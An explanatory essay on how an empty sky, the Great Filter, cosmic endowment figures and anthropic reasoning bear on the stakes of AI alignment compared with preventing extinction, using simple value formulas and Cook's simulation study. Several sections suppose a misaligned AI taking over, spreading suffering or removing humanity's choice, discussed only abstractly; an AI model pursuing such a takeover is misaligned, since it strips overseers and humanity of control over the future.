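# How the Fermi paradox changes the expected stakes of AI alignment

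## What is at stake in aligning AI, and how could an empty sky change it?

The Fermi paradox is that astronomers have found no trace of extraterrestrial civilizations, although there are so many stars that even a modest chance of technological life around each one would seem to imply many. AI alignment is the effort to build advanced artificial intelligence whose aims and conduct fit what its makers, or humanity, would endorse on reflection. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that advanced AI could one day settle other galaxies, or help people to do it, and that most of what is good or bad about the future therefore depends on that AI's aims. How much is at stake in alignment depends partly on whether other civilizations exist.

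A misaligned AI has aims that its makers or humanity would not endorse, and it may pursue them very competently. Definitions of alignment vary in strictness. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a strict one. It counts a civilization from Earth as aligned only if the civilization follows some ideal moral standard and has the power to act on it, which requires good governance of AI as well as technical success. One candidate for the standard is "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Some kinds of misalignment are also worse than others. In a 2023 comment quoted in the post, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that an AI promoting suffering would be much worse than one promoting something merely valueless.

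### How much space there is

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described the usable energy now being lost in space as a "common endowment" that an advanced civilization could have turned into worthwhile lives. Here, "cosmic endowment" means the matter and energy that a civilization from Earth could reach and use.

To get a lower bound, Bostrom counted only the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the grouping of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that advanced technology might draw 10⁴² operations per second of computing power from each star, and used 10¹⁷ operations per second as a typical estimate for a human brain. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at a time, so roughly 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for each century that settling the supercluster is delayed. For readers who doubt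 that minds can be simulated, his second estimate assumes ten billion biological people around each star, or 10²³ in all. The two figures differ by fifteen orders of magnitude, but either is large enough for Bostrom's argument.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than expanding quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of their resources, while a permanent failure to expand wastes all of them. He estimated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He defines existential risk as the risk of anything that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A misaligned AI could curtail that potential even if intelligent life survived.

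The supercluster is a small part of what lies within reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a light signal leaving Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates this limit and calls the sphere inside it the affectable universe. The sphere holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, which is less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can in principle observe now. It loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion, so losing 1% takes 50 million years. Ord and Bostrom agree that a civilization has time to wait if waiting makes it safer.

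Spacecraft are slower than light, so the reachable universe, the region that probes leaving Earth about now could ever get to, is smaller than the region light could reach. A craft that keeps up a constant fraction of light speed covers that fraction of the distance, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so at 10% of light speed only a thousandth of the matter is within reach. Cosmic expansion also slows a coasting craft, which Ord estimates can reduce the distance it covers by up to half. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, nonetheless argue that launching probes to the entire reachable universe would be a relatively simple task for a civilization that already spanned the stars. A forum summary of their paper, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, gives 116 million reachable galaxies for probes at half light speed, 762 million at 80%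 and 4.13 billion at 99%. Ord's cube rule gives about 2.5 billion at half light speed, and coasting probably explains part of the difference.

It is unclear how much of this matter anyone could use. According to Ord, 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or plasma that may be too thin to use.

The figures also assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant. A review article, *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025), reports that the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration found evidence against this, at more than three standard deviations, by combining its distance measurements with other data. The signal may have a more ordinary explanation. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated twenty observers in a universe whose dark energy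 is constant on average. Because matter was unevenly distributed, one of them inferred values consistent with the instrument's. If dark energy does vary but thins out slowly enough as space grows that the expansion keeps accelerating, Ord expects roughly similar results, with a finite number of galaxies in reach. If it grows denser, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms (the "Big Rip"), and a civilization might have much less time to achieve anything. If the acceleration ended for good, the limit on reachable galaxies would vanish, but a civilization would eventually meet others on every side, however rare they were, so its territory would probably still be finite.

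### The silence and the Great Filter

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses the name "Fermi observation" for the fact that we see no sign of other civilizations, on Earth or in the sky. The term is more neutral than "paradox" because it leaves open whether this is puzzling.

The economist Robin Hanson gave the standard argument that an empty sky carries information in *The Great Filter* (1998). He starts from the fact that life on Earth tends to spread into every niche it can use. A civilization able to cross space could spread even if only a few of its members wanted to leave. Once its settlements are too far apart for any one disaster to destroy them all, only another expanding civilization should be able to stop it. Settlers would also rearrange what they found, for instance by surrounding stars with energy collectors. But the asteroid belt, Jupiter and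 the Sun look undisturbed, and ordinary lifeless physics accounts well for the nearby stars and for other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's result widens the puzzle, because if travel between galaxies is fairly easy, the absence of settlers from other galaxies also needs an explanation.

This inference is limited. Astronomers see distant galaxies as they were long ago, so Hanson's conclusion covers only civilizations whose expansion could have reached us or become visible to us by now. Ord shows that a civilization spreading at half the speed of light remains invisible from Earth until it has covered half the distance here, and that the warning time shrinks towards zero as its speed approaches that of light. A civilization could also delay any activity visible from afar. The silence is therefore compatible with our being alone, but also with others already being on their way.

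Hanson calls the explanation, whatever it turns out to be, the Great Filter. *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021) defines it as the obstacles that keep simple dead matter from becoming a civilization visible on astronomical scales. His 1998 essay lists nine steps along the way: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our own present stage, and the expansion into space. He counted about a billion trillion stars in our past universe, none of which had produced an expanding civilization that we can detect, so at least one step must be very improbable. Hanson calculates that eleven hurdles, each with odds of about one in a hundred, would be enough, so the improbability need not come from a single event.

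An early filter gives us little reason to worry about our future because we have already passed it, while a late one still lies ahead. Hanson regards most discoveries of alien life as bad news because they make a late filter more likely. Finding that simple cells arose independently on Mars, for example, would remove one candidate for an early filter. He suspects that most of the filter lies in biological evolution, the part he thinks we understand least. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord are more hopeful. They argue that the estimates behind the paradox are so uncertain that an empty galaxy should never have surprised anyone, and that it gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival.

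### Three outcomes

These ideas have different implications for AI, which a simple model can separate. Let S be the share of the reachable universe that a civilization or AI from Earth would claim before anyone else. Suppose the long-run future takes one of three forms.

| What happens | Who ends up with the share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| An aligned AI expands | People and AI from Earth | S × v |
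| A misaligned AI expands | The misaligned AI | S × u |
| Nothing from Earth expands | Other civilizations take a fraction q; the rest stays empty | S × q × a |

The average value per unit of space is v under aligned AI, u under misaligned AI and a under aliens. Any of these could be negative, most obviously u, given MacAskill's point about suffering. The replacement fraction, q, runs from 0, if nobody else would ever come, to 1, if others would take the whole share in our absence. The third row covers both extinction and a humanity that survives but never leaves home. The table omits what happens on Earth, which is too small to matter at this scale, and assumes that the two kinds of AI expand equally fast.

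If the three outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expected value of the future is S(p₁v + p₂u + p₃qa). The value of changing one outcome into another is then a subtraction:

- turning misalignment into alignment gains Sv − Su, or **S(v − u)**;
- turning extinction into aligned expansion gains Sv − Sqa, or **S(v − qa)**.

Moving one percentage point of probability gains a hundredth of these amounts. A third possible change, from extinction to misaligned expansion, gains S(u − qa). This is a loss whenever aliens would have made better use of the space than the AI does.

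In his 2023 comment, MacAskill thought one could reasonably assume a 90% chance that aliens would settle the solar systems we would otherwise settle, and suppose that their civilizations would be about as valuable as ours. If we read this as q = 0.9 and a = v, the gain from preventing extinction is a tenth of Sv. The gain from aligning an AI that would otherwise have filled the same space with nothing of value (u = 0) is still the whole of Sv. Without aliens, the two gains would be equal.

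Each inference from the silence affects a different part of these formulas. If others are expanding, they limit S. The Center on Long-Term Risk's simulation study *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* describes one illustrative world in which a civilization from Earth gets about 0.1% of the space open to it and another in which it gets 31%. A smaller S shrinks every gain in proportion, so it cannot by itself determine whether alignment ranks above or below survival. S does matter when comparing either of them with a cause whose value does not grow with territory, such as relieving poverty now. It also matters to someone unsure which world they are in, because their choice makes a bigger difference where S is large. The decision weight of a possible world is its probability multiplied by that difference, and the probability depends on disputed rules for reasoning from our own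 existence.

Replacement by others enters through q and a, which appear only in the third row, so it can lower the value of preventing extinction but does not change S(v − u). The 2025 forum post states this as two hypotheses. Under "civ-saturation", most of the space is taken whether or not anyone from Earth expands, so q is close to 1. Under "civ-similarity", aliens produce about as much value per unit as a civilization from Earth would on average across aligned and misaligned futures. The hypothesis uses an average because nobody knows in advance which kind Earth will produce.

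A late Great Filter raises p₃. The gain from moving each point of probability from misalignment to alignment stays the same, but there are fewer points to move. Suppose some research would raise the share of expanding futures that are aligned by ten percentage points. If the chance that anything from Earth expands is 80%, the research moves eight points of probability. If a late filter has cut that chance to 1%, it moves a tenth of a point.

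All of this rests on a view of value that many people reject. The view is impartial, so a good life counts the same whoever lives it and wherever, and value adds up over space, so twice the territory is worth twice as much. Bostrom's argument makes much the same assumptions and also assumes no discount for distance in time, though he thinks it still holds if only a significant part of what matters adds up in this way. Someone who believes that our obligations are mainly to people who already exist would not count the unlived lives, and so would leave out most of S unless some people alive today survive long enough to benefit from it.

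The other assumption is that whoever arrives first keeps the space. This fits Hanson's picture, in which an expansion halts only where it meets another, since neither side would have an obvious way to dislodge the other. The accounting also counts territory at full value even if aliens reach it late. Ord gives some reason to accept this. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a latecomer who could tap the energy in matter itself would have lost very little. But civilizations that meet might fight, trade or merge, and then the border between them would not determine what each one gets. In a reply to MacAskill quoted in the forum post, Ord says that civilizations could interact in many ways and that it is not clear which model is best.

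## Does being alone raise the value of aligning AI?

If no other civilization ever enters the reachable universe, a civilization or AI from Earth could claim all of it. Nobody else would take the space if Earth's expansion failed, so the replacement fraction q is zero. Several philosophers argue that human choices matter far more in such a universe than in a populated one. Their argument gives a reason to care about alignment, but also much the same reason to care about everything else that could end humanity's future.

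According to Guy Kahane's *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), Lucretius, Giordano Bruno and Kepler were among the many earlier thinkers who were confident that the universe was full of life, and Kant would have bet everything he had on intelligent life on other planets. Such beliefs once made human extinction less frightening, according to Popular Science's *Aliens used to keep our fear of extinction at bay*. This kind of reassurance is still common. A Common Dreams opinion piece (2021) about Holden Karnofsky, who writes on humanity's long-term future, raises the objection that if we don't populate the Milky Way, someone else surely will. Karnofsky's answer, which draws on the paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, is that intelligent life is probably extremely rare.

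### The argument and its premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. Almost everything good that the future could contain would be outside Earth, because almost all the matter and energy is there.
2. No other civilization will use that matter and energy.
3. Left alone, it contains little or nothing of value.
4. If humanity failed, no other species from Earth would take its place.
5. More good lives make a better universe, even if the people living them would otherwise never have existed.

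If all five premises are true, any good that Earth's successors fail to do with the reachable universe is permanently lost. The probability of the second premise is still disputed, but its consequences are worth working out first.

Kahane gives the most careful defence of the general idea, although he is writing about human significance rather than space settlement. He argues that we have value and that, if we are alone, nothing else in the universe does, so we matter more than anything else in it. He distinguishes value from significance, which is how much attention something deserves given everything else of value in view. For example, a person in agony stands out in an empty hall, however large, but not among rows of other sufferers. Kahane adds that rarity may increase our value, as it does for the remains of an ancient statue, and that nobody could easily replace us.

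Only some of this affects the formulas for what is at stake. If value adds up across galaxies, saving one is worth the same however many others contain good lives, so a loss of significance does not change the stakes. A bonus for rarity would raise v, the value of each unit of space under aligned AI. The variable q measures replaceability, which depends only on civilizations that could reach our part of space. Civilizations too far away to ever reach it would make us less significant in Kahane's sense, but the space would still go unused if we failed.

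In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, Ord credits Martin Rees, Max Tegmark and Carl Sagan with the idea that humanity's survival and conduct would have cosmic importance if we were alone. He considers several ways we might be alone. If humans are the only beings able to judge right from wrong, only they can steer the universe towards what is good. If they are the only beings able to investigate the universe, it may never be understood without them. If Earth is the only place with life, only humans can protect that life from natural disasters and eventually spread it.

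These versions have different implications for AI. A misaligned AI might understand the universe very well, so its takeover would not necessarily end the universe's chance of being understood, but it would end the chance of steering things towards the good, unless its own aims happened to be good. Ord counts any moral agents we create as part of "humanity", so he does not require our successors to be biological. Kahane likewise thinks it matters that beings like us exist, but not especially that they are human.

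The argument has other supporters. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which also discusses the Fermi paradox, makes a moral case for space settlement. In *The Silent Sky and the Test Ahead*, Jim Rutt says humanity may be the only form in which matter has begun to ask what it is. He counts a future that locks intelligence from Earth into a state where flourishing never returns as an existential risk. That description would fit a misaligned AI that nobody could remove. Ord puts little weight on our being alone. He finds the reasons based on present and future people more convincing, and offers cosmic significance as one of several further considerations.

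### How much alignment gains

Suppose the reachable universe is 100 units of space, all of it open to Earth, so S = 100. With q = 0, an aligned expansion gains 100v compared with extinction. It also gains 100v compared with a misaligned AI filling the space with nothing of value (u = 0). The gains are equal because, on this accounting, an empty universe is as bad as one full of worthless machinery.

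In a universe with neighbours, by contrast, Earth could claim 30 units, and aliens as good as us would take 90% of those if we disappeared. Alignment then gains 30v and preventing extinction gains 3v. Someone who stopped believing in the neighbours and came to believe we are alone should therefore raise the value of alignment about threefold and the value of preventing extinction about thirtyfold, so that alignment is no longer worth more than preventing extinction.

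The tie also depends on u being zero. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, argues that likely futures do not divide neatly into the extremely good and the comparatively worthless. If that is right, a misaligned AI could produce a universe of middling value. It could also produce one that is worse than nothing. The gains when S = 100 and q = 0 are:

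| Value per unit under misaligned AI | From misalignment to alignment | From extinction to aligned AI | From extinction to misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3v | 70v | 100v | 30v |
| 0 | 100v | 100v | 0 |
| −v | 200v | 100v | −100v |

In the top row, preventing extinction matters more than alignment, and even a badly aligned AI is better than an empty universe, which could be true if the AI or minds it created had lives worth living. The bottom row reverses both results. Which row applies depends on how good or bad a misaligned AI's universe would be, and the absence of aliens is no evidence about that.

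The table also overstates the value of work against extinction, because preventing a pandemic does not guarantee that the survivors will build an aligned AI. Suppose that half of the futures in which humanity survives other dangers end with a misaligned AI that produces nothing of value. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point then gains 0.5v on average, while moving one percentage point from misalignment to alignment gains 1v. Alignment work has this advantage whether or not we have neighbours.

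Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, instead divide the problem into "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, and "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we do. Extinction and a worthless AI takeover both count as failures to survive. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and the future, if we survive, achieves 10% of its potential value. With 100 units of space, the expected value is 100v × 0.8 × 0.1, or 8v, where v is now the best achievable value per unit. Adding ten percentage points to Surviving raises this to 9v, and adding ten to Flourishing raises it to 16v. Their argument for working on Flourishing assumes that we are already closer to the ceiling on Surviving. Being alone changes only the amount of space, so it cannot favour one over the other. Alignment in the strict sense, which includes good governance,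 would improve both.

### Is empty space worth nothing?

The third premise is that an unsettled universe contains almost nothing of value. One objection Kahane considers is that natural beauty has some value even if nobody sees it, as the philosopher G. E. Moore once held. If that is true of the Grand Canyon, it is presumably also true of the Valles Marineris on Mars and of canyons on countless other planets, and their combined value might exceed that of all life on Earth. Kahane finds this absurd, since few people would think an asteroid had improved the world if it killed everyone but left magnificent craters. He concludes that such places either matter only when someone contemplates them, or matter so much less than thinking and feeling beings that no number of canyons could outweigh us.

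Readers who disagree with him should assign some value to leaving the universe untouched. If untouched space is worth e per unit, preventing extinction gains S(v − e), which is less than before. Alignment still gains S(v − u), because both aligned and misaligned AI would disturb the space, though an aligned AI might choose to preserve much of it. Valuing untouched space therefore lowers the value of survival relative to that of alignment, although most people probably put e close to zero.

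### Who loses if the galaxies stay empty?

The fifth premise is the most controversial. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and in the simplest version nobody loses by never being born. An empty galaxy is then worse for no one, whether or not aliens would have filled it, so being alone doesn't raise the stakes. Misaligned AI could still harm people alive today, but that harm would be just as bad in a crowded universe.

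Ord replies that such views have trouble explaining why we should avoid polluting the future or creating terrible futures. He adds that all but the least plausible of them support protecting future generations from catastrophes such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. These replies strengthen the case for alignment, since a misaligned AI might leave generations of people alive under its control, but they don't strengthen the argument from solitude, because the absence of aliens wouldn't make those generations worse off.

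Ord also answers the view that extinction isn't bad because nobody would be left to mind. This idea comforted him when he was younger, but he came to see it as Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us because we will not feel it. Dying early is bad, Ord says, because it takes away the good years a person would have had, and extinction shortens humanity's life in the same way. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, unlike someone who dies early, most of the people lost to extinction would never have existed. For Ord's argument to work, either humanity as a whole must count as a victim or the absence of those lives must be bad in itself. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found his case for caring about the long-term future incomplete.

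On average views, the value of a universe depends on how well its inhabitants live on average, regardless of their number. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose their lives average 1 on some scale of well-being and that future lives, with aligned AI, would average 5. Ten trillion future people would raise the average over all of history to about 4.96, and a thousand times as many would raise it only to about 5.00. One well-run planetary system would therefore raise the average nearly as much as billions of galaxies would. Alignment still matters because it affects how good those lives are. A misaligned AI that created no conscious beings would leave the average at 1, as extinction would.

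Average views also require us to be alone in a stricter sense. Everyone in the universe counts towards the average, including people in galaxies that will never have contact with ours. If there are enough of them, nothing that people or AI from Earth do can change the average much. Astronomers can't rule this out by finding no sign of aliens, because the universe may extend far beyond what they can see.

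Diminishing returns make the enormous numbers of stars and galaxies matter much less. Suppose the value of x units of good civilization is x/(x + 1), as a share of the highest value possible. One unit achieves half the maximum, ten achieve 91% and a hundred achieve 99%. If the reachable universe could hold a hundred units, losing nine-tenths of it would reduce its potential value by only about 8%, though losing all of it would still reduce that value to zero.

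But being alone can matter more on this view than on views where value simply adds up. Suppose good alien lives count towards the same maximum and distant aliens already hold 100 equally good units. Adding 100 units from Earth raises the total from 99.0% of the maximum to 99.5%. If we are alone, the same 100 units raise it from zero to 99%, a gain about 200 times as large. This is close to Kahane's idea that a small amount of value matters more when there is none elsewhere. In this case too, extinction and an AI that creates nothing of value would lose the same amount, so alignment is again no more important than survival.

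Discounting the future would remove nearly all of the stakes, because settling other galaxies would take billions of years. Ord notes that at a discount rate of 5% a year, which economists often use, the entire future is worth only about 20 times as much as next year. He accepts discounting for money but rejects it for well-being, because it would imply that sparing one person a headache a million years from now is better than saving a billion people from agony a million years after that.

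### The worst futures

Kahane observes that if we are alone and create hell on Earth, we make the universe itself bad. An AI that spread suffering to other star systems would do this on a much larger scale, and in an empty universe no other civilization could compete with it for territory.

Suppose someone who gives most weight to suffering counts an aligned future as neutral, because its joys roughly balance whatever suffering remains, and a misaligned one at −5 per unit of space. Alignment then gains 500 on the 100 units of space. Preventing extinction gains nothing if the expansion that follows is aligned, and loses 500 if it is misaligned. For this person, solitude does put alignment ahead of work against extinction. It also makes extinction look acceptable, since an empty universe contains no suffering.

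Ord argues that even people who expect the future to be bad on balance have reason to preserve humanity for now. He thinks it is extremely valuable to know whether humanity's future is worth having, and that our descendants will be much better placed to find out, so it is best to keep the choice open for them. But this argument works only if they can act on what they learn. An aligned AI could help them decide, and even help them leave the galaxies alone if that turned out to be best. A misaligned AI would probably take the decision away from them, and then humanity's survival would not have kept the choice open. Ord's argument therefore supports alignment more strongly than it supports survival alone.

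### Could another species from Earth replace us?

Even if there are no aliens, humanity's extinction might not leave the universe empty, because another intelligent species could evolve on Earth. In an interview with Big Think, Ord calls this a kind of safety net but thinks it is much less likely to work than people imagine. He says Earth took about 4.5 billion years to reach its present state and probably has only about 500 million more before it becomes too hot for complex life. Other estimates put the remaining habitable time at one to two billion years.

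Bruce Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, compares the prospects of life from Earth with and without humans. Let A be the chance that humans avoid extinction and "transcend oblivion", B the chance that new intelligent life evolves if they do not, and C the chance that the new species succeeds where they failed. Human extinction would improve life's prospects only if B × C were greater than A. If the new species would be as likely to succeed as humans, C equals A, and B × C cannot exceed A because B is at most 1. Tonn concludes that humans offer life on Earth its best chance.

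A replacement species can still reduce the loss from extinction, and the delay before it appears would matter little. At the present rate of loss, cosmic expansion would put about a tenth of the reachable universe out of reach in 500 million years, leaving the newcomers about 90 of the 100 units. Suppose B is 20% and C, which must include the newcomers' success in aligning their own AI, is 50%. The replacement's expected value is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 90v, or 9v, so preventing extinction gains 91v instead of 100v. If B were 90%, it would gain about 60v. Aligning an AI that would otherwise expand still gains the full 100v. The possibility of a replacement therefore gives alignment a modest lead over preventing extinction, and a large one only if the new species is nearly certain both to appear and to succeed.

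Biologists disagree about B. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris points out that evolution has produced eyes, wings and streamlined bodies many times in unrelated lineages, and he regards self-conscious intelligence as another likely result. Crows use tools, dolphins solve problems and octopuses escape from their enclosures, but these examples support him only up to a point, since none of these species has come close to building a technological civilization. Stephen Jay Gould, also a palaeontologist, argued that the history of life would turn out entirely differently if we could replay it. Big Think's writer calls the return of intelligence an overwhelmingly safe bet, which goes well beyond what Ord told him.

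Solitude is also in some tension with a high value for B, because if intelligence evolved easily, we might expect to find it elsewhere. The two are compatible if the improbable part of the Great Filter comes early, for example at the origin of life or of complex cells. A disaster that killed every human would probably spare many animals, so a new intelligent species would not have to repeat those steps. If the improbable step was instead the one from clever animals to toolmakers, intelligence like ours would probably not evolve on Earth again after human extinction.

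However likely it is that another intelligent species would evolve to replace us, that possibility reduces the expected loss from extinction but not from a lasting AI takeover. A misaligned AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave the Earth to whatever evolved next, much as a pandemic would. One that kept running could spread into space long before any new species appeared. Even if it stayed on Earth, it could use the planet for its own purposes or stop a rival from emerging, and if there were no one else in the universe, the rest of space would then stay empty.

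## Does our own existence show that others exist?

It is hard to know whether anyone else will use the reachable universe. Researchers who work from much the same astronomy put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe anywhere from less than 0.1% to 95%. They differ mostly in what they conclude from our existence. In a large enough universe, somebody would exist even if life almost never started, and they too would find that it had started on their own planet. So life on Earth may be weaker evidence that life starts easily than it looks.

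### Leaving our existence out

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord draw no special conclusion from our existence. They estimate how many detectable civilizations the Milky Way contains with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the average lifetime of a detectable civilization. People usually enter one best guess for each factor, which can be misleading. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* illustrates this with a toy example in which nine factors determine the chance of a civilization at each star, and each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Entering the average, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations on average, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. If each factor instead takes a random value from its range, the galaxy is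 empty about 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" applies this idea to the Drake equation in two ways. The first draws each factor at random from published estimates, many times over, and gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The second uses the paper's own judgement of how uncertain the science is, which raises those figures to 52% and 38%. The lack of any sign of other civilizations raises them further, by an amount that depends on which observations one counts. Radio searches of nearby stars barely change the 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. A survey of 100,000 galaxies, which found none where a civilization was using most of the starlight, raises it to 54%. The strongest evidence, that nobody seems to have settled our part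 of the galaxy, raises it to 85%.

One criticism is that the 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe depends almost entirely on how "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" treats the origin of life. The paper assumes that life would start about once on a typical habitable planet, but with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. If we were instead confident that life starts on at least 1% of habitable planets, the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy would be at least 10⁻⁷, even if every other factor took the lowest value the paper allows. The paper counts us as alone in the observable universe only if that number is below 10⁻¹⁰, so the 38% would fall to zero.

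Their defence is that nobody knows enough chemistry to justify the 1%. The first living thing may have needed a long and specific sequence of molecules, and the places where it could form may have ranged from whole oceans to pockets of brine. Life's early appearance on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems that life starts easily, because if intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life started early will have anyone on them to notice. The wide range is reasonable until someone discovers how life begins, but the exact percentages deserve little trust. In an online FAQ about *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg accepts the description "armchair astrobiology".

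### One example, three rules

Suppose only two hypotheses remain, that civilizations arise once per 10²⁰ stars or once per 10³⁰ stars, and they seem equally likely. The observable universe has very roughly 10²² stars, so the first hypothesis implies that it contains about a hundred civilizations, and the second implies that we are almost certainly alone in it. A much larger region with 10⁴⁰ stars would contain 10²⁰ civilizations under the first hypothesis and 10¹⁰ under the second, so it would probably contain someone like us either way.

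Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were a random draw from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. If the reference class is everyone living in a civilization at our stage, and the same proportion of them see what we see under both hypotheses, then our observations leave the odds at one to one.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should reason as if we were drawn at random from everyone who might have existed, so we should weight each hypothesis by the number of people it puts in our situation. The hypothesis that civilizations are common puts ten billion times as many people in our situation as the hypothesis that they are rare, so the probability that they are rare falls from a half to about one in ten billion.

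Under Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT), the probabilities stay at a half, and we decide by considering what our choices would achieve. In a big enough universe, there are other people in exactly our position. One estimate by Max Tegmark, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk study, puts your nearest identical copy about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. Your copies reason as you do and reach the same decisions, so you are in effect choosing for all of them. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, should therefore give the common hypothesis ten billion times as much weight, assuming that each civilization affects about the same amount of space. An average utilitarian should not, because there would also be ten billion times as many people overall, leaving the copies with no more influence on the average.

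Even under SIA, the silence limits how common civilizations are likely to be. If they arose once per 10¹⁰ stars, there would be a trillion of them in the observable universe, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us by now, provided that travel between galaxies is possible. The absence of any visitors counts against that hypothesis far more strongly than SIA counts in its favour. SIA therefore favours the highest density of civilizations at which an empty sky is still reasonably likely, which means neighbours who are far away but will eventually reach us.

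### Cook's model

Tristan Cook's Center on Long-Term Risk study applied all three rules to a single detailed model. He treats the path from a bare planet to a civilization as a series of steps. A planet gets repeated chances at some steps, perhaps including the origin of life, and a single chance at others, such as having the right initial conditions. A repeatable step is "hard" if it would usually take much longer than the planet stays habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all in time grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. With three hard steps, a planet habitable for 50 billion years is about a thousand times as likely to produce a civilization as one habitable for 5 billion.

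Cook then sets a prior for each unknown, meaning the probabilities he gives its possible values before looking at the evidence:

- **Hard steps.** In his "balanced" prior, each additional hard step is 65% as likely as the one before. A "bullish" prior, with more life, uses 30%, and a "bearish" one uses 80%. Each step has an expected duration between 1 billion and 10²⁰ billion years.
- **Other steps.** The easier repeatable steps together take 0.1 to 4.5 billion years. The chance of passing all the single-chance steps is also uncertain.
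- **Habitability.** The longest-lived habitable planets last between 5 billion and 20,000 billion years, the upper limit being the lifetime of the smallest red dwarf stars. The early universe may or may not have been too hostile for advanced life.
- **Expansion.** Between 1% and 100% of civilizations go on to expand, at a speed whose median is half that of light.

The balanced prior gives about an even chance that fewer than one civilization arises, on average, in a volume the size of the observable universe. Cook chose it partly to resemble the estimates of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord.

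Next he combines these numbers with the history of star formation to work out when civilizations would appear, leaving out those whose planet an expanding civilization has already taken. If x is the average number of expanding civilizations that would have reached a given place by some date, the chance that the place is still free is e⁻ˣ. So 37% of space is still free when x is 1, and less than 1% when x is 5.

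Finally, Cook updates on the evidence that we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that formed about 4.5 billion years ago and has about a billion habitable years left, and that we see no expanding civilizations. The update multiplies the prior probability of each possible world by a number that depends on the rule. Let L be the number of civilizations whose situation matches ours, T the number of all civilizations that arise, f the fraction that expand, V the territory that an expanding civilization from Earth would get, and W the total territory of all expanding civilizations.

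| Rule | Multiply the prior by | Alone, bullish prior | Alone, balanced prior | Alone, bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | L | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | L × f × V | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, observers in civilizations that have not expanded | L ÷ T | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | L ÷ W | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | L × f × V ÷ W | 70% | 89% | 94% |

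"Alone" here means that no other civilization arises in a volume the size of the observable universe. The ADT rows show how much of a person's concern should go to worlds where we are alone, rather than the probability that we are. Replacing the bullish prior with the bearish one raises the first SSA figure by 28 points, while replacing SSA with SIA lowers it from 85% to almost nothing. Cook also tried versions in which expanding civilizations run simulations full of people like us, and none of his figures moved from one end of the range to the other.

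SSA ends up well above the prior partly because about a quarter of the balanced prior consists of worlds where light from expanding civilizations would have reached every corner of space by now. Nobody in those worlds could see an empty sky, so every rule excludes them. They are all crowded, so excluding them raises the probability of uncrowded worlds.

The other reason is that SSA favours worlds in which a civilization like ours is typical. If planets around long-lived red dwarfs were good places for life, most civilizations would arise there in the distant future, and ours would be unusually early. One explanation is that those planets are barren. Another, the idea behind Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, is that expanding civilizations will soon take all the space and prevent later ones from arising. Cook's prior gives substantial weight to barren red dwarfs, so under SSA we can be typical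 without expanding aliens. When he gave every order of magnitude of the unknown quantities equal weight and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance of being alone under SSA fell to 59%. It fell to 40% if our evidence is only that no expanding civilization has reached Earth, since some might be visible without our having noticed. Whether red dwarfs can support advanced life therefore matters to anyone who accepts SSA, whereas someone who accepts SIA expects neighbours either way.

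Cook describes two of his simulated worlds in detail. The first matched our evidence best out of a million random draws, under both SIA and SSA. In it, about 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they already hold 22% of it. They travel at 80% of the speed of light, so their light has reached only 35% of space, and we live in the rest. A civilization from Earth would get about 0.1% of the affectable universe, which is still at least 100,000 galaxies. We would probably see the first of our neighbours in about 1.5 billion years.

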